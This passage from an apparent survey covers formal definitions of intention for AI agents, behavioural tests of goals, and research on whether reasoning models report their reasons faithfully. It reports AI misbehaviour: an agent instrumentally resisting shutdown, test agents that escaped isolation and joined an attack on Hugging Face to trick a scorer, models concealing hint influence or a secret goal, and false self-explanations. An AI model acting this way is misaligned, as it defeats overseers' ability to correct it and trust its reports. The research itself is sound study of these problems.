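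However, if she could have two of the benefits without giving, she would have 80 and keep her money. The second version therefore requires a set of outcomes that would together make another action just as good, with no smaller set within it that would do so. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so the donor intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which comes with the donation, because a pair that is already sufficient doesn't need it.

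The same rule gives the right result for overdetermined actions, like Amelie's trip to see both her friends. But it also implies that an agent intends any benefit she foresees and values enough to have acted for it alone. Davidson thought people can value such a benefit without acting for its sake, which the definition doesn't allow for. This limitation matters less for a program that picks the action with the highest expected score, since everything it values goes into the score.

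The third version deals with luck. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to enter a minefield, the spy gets what he wanted but hasn't intentionally caused it. So we also have to specify the settings, or circumstances, in which the agent intends an outcome, and leave out those in which its action makes no difference. If *a* is what the agent did, *b* is an alternative, and EU stands for expected utility, the condition is:

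> EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with the outcomes in set *Y* fixed as *a* would have made them, in the settings in set *W*)

Neither *Y* nor *W* may contain anything the inequality doesn't need.

Agents also intend the means to their ends. A robot whose task is to fetch coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching the robot off before it has finished. It intends to get the beans because it could skip that step and do just as well if somebody else were certain to supply them. For the same reason, it intends to stay switched on, although nobody gave it that goal. AI safety researchers call such aims instrumental goals, and worry about them because very different tasks might all give an agent a reason to resist interference.

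### Drawing what depends on what

To apply the definition to a system, we need to say what it can do, what its actions affect and what it values. Ward and colleagues put this information into a structural causal influence model, a diagram with three sorts of variable: decisions, which the agent controls; utilities, which measure how well things go for it; and chance variables, which cover everything else in the diagram. Arrows show which variables directly affect which. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Equations specify how each chance or utility variable depends on the variables that affect it, and probabilities cover factors outside the diagram.

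The arrows in the diagram give part of the answer. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to something it values. Bob's decision leads to the payout, and the payout leads to his utility. If he doesn't care about Alice's car, there is no arrow from the car to his utility, so the diagram alone shows that he didn't intend to destroy it.

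In the version with numbers, though, Bob is sorry about the car, so a path runs through it too, and we need the table to see that he didn't intend its destruction. A path is therefore necessary for intention but not sufficient. Ward and colleagues prove that a path is necessary, and also that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities would make the agent intend the outcome.

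### The best outcome and the intended one

Ward and colleagues developed their definition from one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The earlier definition first uses much the same test to find which variables an agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient lives. She then counts as intending to bring about a particular value of such a variable if she considers that value possible and no other possible value would be better for her. So a surgeon intends her patient to live even if he dies during the operation.

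Ward and colleagues object to the second step. They imagine a program that recommends videos and scores points when people watch them. It shows a user addictive material to keep her watching. It would score highest if she fell asleep with the app running, but nothing it recommends can make her do that. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends only that she fall asleep with the app running, because that is the best possible outcome. It doesn't intend her to watch in the ordinary way, although it chose the addictive material to make her do so.

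This objection seems right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves noticed that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but hardly intends to. An agent hopes for the best outcome she thinks possible, but that outcome may have little to do with why she chose one action over another. On Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes according to its own model of the situation, so the program doesn't intend the user to fall asleep.

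Both definitions require us to specify the alternatives to the action. In an example of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative was another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. This matches how we talk, since "Why did you take that job?" can mean "Why that one?" or "Why work at all?" With people, the conversation usually makes clear which we mean. With a language model, which could have produced almost any other text, observers have to choose the alternatives themselves, and their choice can change what the model counts as intending.

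### From beliefs to behaviour

Bob's table describes how things look to Bob. To fill in a similar table for a program, we would need to know what it values and what it believes about cause and effect, which researchers usually can't find out directly. So Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Leaving aside the conditions about smallest sets, an agent intends an outcome if it changes what it does when we make that outcome certain. We test this in the agent's actual environment, without needing to know its goals.

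They prove that the two definitions agree if two conditions hold. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it would choose the best available policy however we changed its environment. It must also depart from the alternative we are comparing only when it gains by doing so. Without this second condition, Bob might set the fire out of habit in the lightning case, where setting it and doing nothing are equally good, and we would wrongly conclude that he hadn't intended the garage to burn down.

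Real agents are never optimal in every situation. The behavioural definition also applies to many systems. A thermostat that turns off the heating when somebody lights a fire would count as intending the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, and say the definition is more appropriate the better we can model a system as rational. This is close to Dennett's view. Someone who thinks that goals are inner states can still use the behavioural test, but only as evidence.

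### A coin, an ambulance and a banana

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied their test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin. In the original game, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a program trained on this version, the program ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Making the coin easy to get didn't change what the program did, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. A second program, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

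Nobody could have told these programs apart by watching them play the original game, because both would have collected the coin. The test shows only that the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason for the first program to run to the end. To rule out the coin as one of several motives, researchers would have to fix every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say isn't feasible.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help.

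In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if he had already said the word. When he said "apple" instead, it kept hinting, so it hadn't been trying to get him to say "apple". When they told it that he would say "banana" only after he had said "monkey", it first tried to get him to say "monkey", and then moved on.

These demonstrations used only a handful of prompts and were not a systematic study. Researchers also only told GPT-4 that an ambulance was coming, whereas in the coin test they actually moved the coin. The added sentence was meant to fix an outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 new information that could affect its answer in other ways.

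### When the test corrects the agent

One of Ward and colleagues' own examples shows how much this can matter. A user gave GPT-4 instructions in French for making C-4, an explosive, and asked for a translation, which it provided. When he made the same request but added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. GPT-4 acted differently when the user was certain to have this knowledge, so a naive application of the test implies that it had originally intended to teach him to make explosives.

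Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. If so, its subjective causal model, its representation of what causes what, would have contained a translation but no explosive. Like the nephew who unknowingly ran over his uncle, it would not have known what it was doing, so it would not have intended to teach anybody about explosives.

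Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along what it was translating. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless, and the word "C-4" may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. If so, Ward and colleagues think it may have intended to instruct the user after all.

On the first interpretation, the test commits the conditional fallacy. It is meant to show what GPT-4 would do if the user already knew how to make C-4, but telling GPT-4 this also corrects its mistake about the text, and so changes what the test is meant to measure. Researchers could also run a test in which they tell GPT-4 that the text is about C-4 without saying anything about what the user knows. If it still refused, its refusal wouldn't depend on the user already having the knowledge, and we would lose the evidence that it had intended to teach him. This wouldn't show which of the two interpretations was correct,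 though, because on both of them the mention of C-4 is what changed GPT-4's response.

### Which descriptions does the model contain?

The diagram also limits how we can describe what an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will stop in time only if it hits a man standing there. Suppose someone diverts the trolley. If our model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, she intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If the model has only a variable for his death, she intends his death.

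This is the problem of Bennett's bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the simpler model is appropriate if the person at the lever can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The rule is sensible, but we can apply it only if we already know how she thinks about what she is doing.

A seemingly minor choice of variables can also produce odd results. Studying has a utility of −1 for a student but will get her good grades and a job, each with a utility of 10. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she intends to get good grades but not to get the job. If she were certain to get good grades whether or not she studied, she would also get the job and would have no need to study, so the smallest sufficient set contains only the grades. If we add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and assign the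 utility of the grades to that variable instead, she counts as intending to get the job too. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same problem because it uses the same rule about smallest sets.

A causal model needs separate variables for "sawing a plank" and "sawing Smith's plank" to represent Anscombe's man as doing only the first intentionally. A person can tell us which descriptions she had in mind, and is usually right about at least some of them. But observers choose the variables for a program, so they may ascribe to it an intention under a description that corresponds to nothing in its processing.

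### Measuring how hard an agent tries

More recently, researchers have asked how strongly a system pursues a goal, as well as whether it has one. In 2024, MacDermott and others proposed that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. But a mouse that is pursuing the cheese might also score low because it isn't very good at mazes.

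Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as

> (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance given the agent's abilities − random performance)

They asked language models to build towers from three to five blocks, using slightly unreliable measurements. To estimate a model's abilities, they tested it separately on parts of the task, such as working out the height of one block. Suppose picking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model could manage 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, but it actually manages 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

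Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task, although they measured reasonably well when that was the whole task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. AI companies have since released far more capable models, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing the stated goal half-heartedly or pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly.

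Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is then as good as every other, so we can't distinguish searching from wandering. Everitt and colleagues' formula is also undefined here, because the best and random performances are the same, which leads to division by zero. We could deal with this by using the mouse's own model of the maze, which does contain cheese. But then we need to know what is in that model, and behavioural measures were supposed to make this unnecessary.

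Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection is that we can always describe a goal more finely. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow? We can answer some of these questions by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be others. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

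This conclusion seems too strong. Once we have chosen the variables, it is a matter of fact whether the mouse changes direction when we move the cheese. Human intentions can be indefinite in a similar way, as Harman suggested about the bomber. We infer only that some questions about the bomber's intentions have no answer, not that the bomber has no intentions.

Any test based on behaviour faces a further difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as systems become more capable, their good performance becomes weaker evidence about their goals, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well when that is useful to it. The paper also describes the evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal. If an agent can tell that somebody is testing it, it may behave differently when researchers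 fix an outcome than it would otherwise.

Most of these methods also assume a single agent, with no other agents responding to what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that when two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

### What were OpenAI's agents after?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days, and the research organisation METR published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

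The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. METR concluded that the agents behind the attack seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. This differs from an obvious explanation, which is that they wanted to steal the answers.

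Part of the evidence is that the agents went on even after discovering how to work out the flag for any task without using the flaw. This was like an accidental behavioural test. The flags were already available to them and their behaviour didn't change accordingly, so getting the flags wasn't a sufficient reason for what they did next. They might still have wanted a legitimate solution, but METR notes that many were already very confident that their own task didn't have one.

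The investigators also used the agents' written reasoning. They had other AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, and label the motives these expressed. An agent could have more than one. The labels included:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
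| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two labels, so we can't tell from these counts alone which motive mattered more. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. We also can't assume that what an agent writes while working reveals why it acts.

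One coordinating agent also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected with the software in its own task. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. This kind of adjustment can reveal a purpose, but the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so the agent may just have run out of time.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they hadn't obtained by using the flaw. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags. An observer who modelled the test as it was, without the agents' false belief, would see them forgo an easy success and might infer that they didn't care about passing. To make sense of their behaviour, the observer has to include that belief in the model.

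Their mistake was deep, because an agent that learned the truth could no longer have said that it was looking for a way past the check, though it could still have said that it was trying to pass the test. Researchers could test whether the false belief caused the attack by giving the same tasks to new copies of the agents, telling some of them that nobody would read their records, and seeing whether those agents submitted their flags and stopped. METR had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

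## Do AI systems report their own reasons accurately?

METR's investigators relied partly on what the agents wrote while they worked. Many language models now produce a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read these passages to check what their systems are doing. This helps only if the chain of thought mentions whatever influenced the answer, in which case researchers call it "faithful".

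### Planting a cue

Miles Turpin and colleagues devised the usual test in 2023. They gave models multiple-choice questions with examples in which the correct answer always came first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models followed this pattern when they answered new questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adds that their written reasoning never mentioned such cues.

The result resembles that of the stocking study, but Turpin's group could ask the same model the same question with and without the cue, and so identify which answers changed. Another difference is that the cue, unlike the position of the stockings, could be a consideration to act on, if models act on considerations at all. If the first option has been correct every time, that is some evidence that it will be correct again.

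In 2025, Anthropic published a larger test, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". Yanda Chen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 exam questions with six kinds of hint added, such as a user's opinion or a tag that appeared to contain the answer key. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

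Young then tried similar hints on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, he counted it as influenced by the hint, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a model switched. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and bigger models didn't consistently have higher rates.

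These figures don't show that models have become more candid since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier rate, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his judge more lenient. Classifying Young's data with a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons within his study are more informative. Models acknowledged a hint 35.5% of the time when it was presented as their own answer from an earlier conversation, but 79.4% when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

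Models that work as agents also pick up information from emails, files and web pages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's political or moral outlook. When an answer suited the user, the study checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to suit the user. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came through a software tool than when the same words were in the user's message. They also did so less often when they had to infer the user's outlook from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it.

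Only about half of the answers matched the user's outlook, so some of the matches may have been coincidences, in which case there was no decision to record. But coincidence is unlikely to explain why moving the same words from a message to a tool made such a large difference, 77 percentage points for one model.

Newer models aren't necessarily easier to check: in September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability of reasoning for GPT-6 Astra.

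Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and argues differently each time. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of its arguments probably didn't produce the answer.

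### Asking afterwards

In most of these experiments, researchers did not ask the model why it had chosen its answer, but Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They told three models to list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without interference, more than 99% of the lists included an expected item, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought saying that it should avoid Einstein. In one version, the stated reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and in another, that he was human and the model hated humans.

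The models usually obeyed. When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the models typically said something respectable, such as that they had wanted a diversity of fields. They cited the planted reasoning as follows:

| Model | Hatred of humans and similar grounds | Plausible grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

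The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every list, including the 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists that still contained the expected item when the grounds were plausible. Those lists had no omission to explain. This matters little for the Qwen models, which nearly always left the item out.

We know what these explanations omitted because the inserted sentence was the only change. "I wanted a diversity of fields" can't be the full explanation if the model would almost certainly have included Einstein without the insertion. But the inserted sentence was unlike anything the models would normally produce. A model that disowns it is denying a thought that somebody else put there, although that thought did determine its answer.

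### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes trace how a model reached an answer instead of inferring it from what changes the answer. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 study on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and worked out which features influenced which others.

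When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One gave a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other gave the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it.

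Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the two differ. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic in its head without such help. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes the method. (Morris and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in people.)

The same study compared three longer calculations. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude correctly reported that it was using the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out unaided, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none and seemed to be guessing. When a user suggested that the answer to a problem involving this cosine was 4, Claude worked backwards from that answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude reported that the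 cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its supposed calculation to fit.

These are only a few examples, and the researchers who chose them already suspected what they would find. Their method also captures only part of the model's computation, so Claude may have done calculations they couldn't see. But they tested some of their explanations by altering features and checking how the output changed. When Claude was using its 6-plus-9 feature to predict a date in a text, they replaced it with a 9-plus-9 feature, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

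### Habits that models can describe

Models seem able to report some of their own tendencies accurately. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained existing models further on examples of choices, which for some models were consistently risky. The examples never described the chooser as a risk-taker, but the models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) used a more exact test. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom had to make one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing a flat to buy. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100 for features such as ceiling height. They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per character that followed from those weights. The training never included the weights. The researchers then estimated the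 weights the models were using from new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to report them.

The reported weights correlated 0.54 with the actual ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't had this training, the answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights. Practice at reporting weights for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also made the models' reports more accurate for choices that the researchers hadn't trained them to make in any particular way.

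This is good evidence that models can accurately report what guides their choices, but not that they do so by introspection. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the training that gave the models their preferences may also have taught them to describe those preferences correctly. The models were also always playing a character, so GPT-4o may have learned Macbeth's preference for low ceilings as a fact about him, much as it learned that he murdered Duncan.

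To show that a model has special access to itself, researchers need a comparison with observers like Nisbett and Wilson's. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and found that they predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. But a model might predict its answer by working out the answer, which wouldn't tell it why it gives that answer. Song and colleagues compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities models assigned to those sentences. They found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Agentic Large Language Models*, which reports this result, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

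### Injected concepts

Researchers can also test a model's self-reports by changing its internal activity and asking whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity during ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something connected with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. In a control trial without an injection, it reported nothing unusual.

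Lindsey thinks a report is introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and doesn't rely on the model reading its own output. He also requires that the model represent the state as its own, and not just output the injected word. His experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition. Even with the best choice of where and how strongly to inject the concept, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time. Other details in their reports, such as that the thought seemed to "stand out", may have been made up.

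A model may have information that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model asked whether anyone had injected a concept gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% when someone had and 0.2% when no one had. When the prompt also explained how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose to 39.9% after real injections, but by only 0.6 percentage points when there was no injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise concludes that models process information about their internal states and regulate whether to express it before they answer.

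Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question of reasons. He made it look as if Claude had replied with the word "bread" where it made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. Claude normally said it was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activity before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. So it was apparently checking its earlier states and not just rereading the conversation. By altering those states, Lindsey could also make Claude claim it had intended a reply it never chose, a little like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't picked.

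### Four readings of a false report

Suppose a model changes its answer to a chemistry question from C to B after a hint that a professor favours B. It then writes an explanation that mentions only chemistry. There are at least four ways to understand this:

- **A lie.** The model represents the professor's opinion as what moved it, and conceals this to mislead the reader.
- **A mistaken belief about itself.** It represents itself as having been moved by the chemistry, and it is wrong.
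- **Plausible text with no self-belief behind it.** It produces the kind of explanation that usually accompanies such an answer, without representing anything about why it chose B.
- **An incomplete account.** The chemistry did help to produce the answer, and the explanation leaves out the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones. Many influences act on a model's processing at once, and no short text could list them all. To check whether the stated reasoning mattered even when it didn't mention a hint the model had been given, they replaced that reasoning with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed more than 20% of the answers. The hint seems to have worked partly through the stated reasoning, perhaps by steering the model towards arguments for the hinted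 answer.

They also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a professor, one small model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Even a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would reach 89% over 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but occasional mentions don't rule out deception. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a hidden tag or a pattern of black squares, so incompleteness may explain some omissions but not others.

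Some accounts are false, not just incomplete. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 is one example. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes others, in which models denied seeing a hint that they were using.

If a model's explanation doesn't come from a belief about itself, changing how the model reaches its answer shouldn't change the explanation. Researchers could disable one of Claude's two routes for adding, or find a model that adds in some third way, and ask again. If the model always said that it carried the 1, they could conclude that the explanation came from textbooks. This is the most natural reading of the addition case, given how Claude learned to explain sums, but the published example doesn't establish it.

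A mistaken belief should affect more than one of Claude's answers. If Claude believed that it carried the 1, it should also predict that it would make more mistakes in sums with a lot of carrying, and give the same account when asked in a different way. Researchers might also find an internal representation of the false claim and show that altering it changed all these answers together. The "bread" experiment comes closest to this, since changing an earlier state changed what Claude said about its own intention. People who agree with Dennett would call such a consistent pattern a belief, though Shanahan would probably be more careful with the word.

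The evidence that models lie about their reasons is strongest when a model mentions an influence in its chain of thought but omits it from its final answer. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. However, he had asked the models to select an answer, not to say what had influenced them, so the omissions need not have been deceptive. Hao and colleagues did ask about influences, and they found strong patterns of activity associated with deception and flattery while models were giving false explanations. But an accusing question might also activate these patterns. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing the patterns made the models cite the real cause.

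What a liar admits should also depend on what she stands to lose. Qwen3-235B's behaviour fits this, since it was four times as likely to admit to a respectable reason for leaving out Einstein as to admit to hating humans. Young's results don't fit, because his models were most open about hints that involved cheating. When Gema and colleagues told models that somebody would monitor their reasoning, the effects were small and differed from model to model.

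Anthropic has also studied a version of Claude that researchers had given a secret goal. They trained it to exploit some known biases in the program that scored its answers, and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to exploit other biases that it had not been trained to exploit, for example by adding an unrequested verse to a poem, and became reluctant to reveal its goal when asked. Inside the model, a feature representing the biases was active in all 100 test conversations, and suppressing such features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. So the model did represent the information it concealed, and that information influenced what it did. But the penalties might have taught it only to avoid certain sentences, much as a child can learn not to say a word without knowing what it means. To show that it was lying, researchers would also have to find that it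 represented its denials as false.
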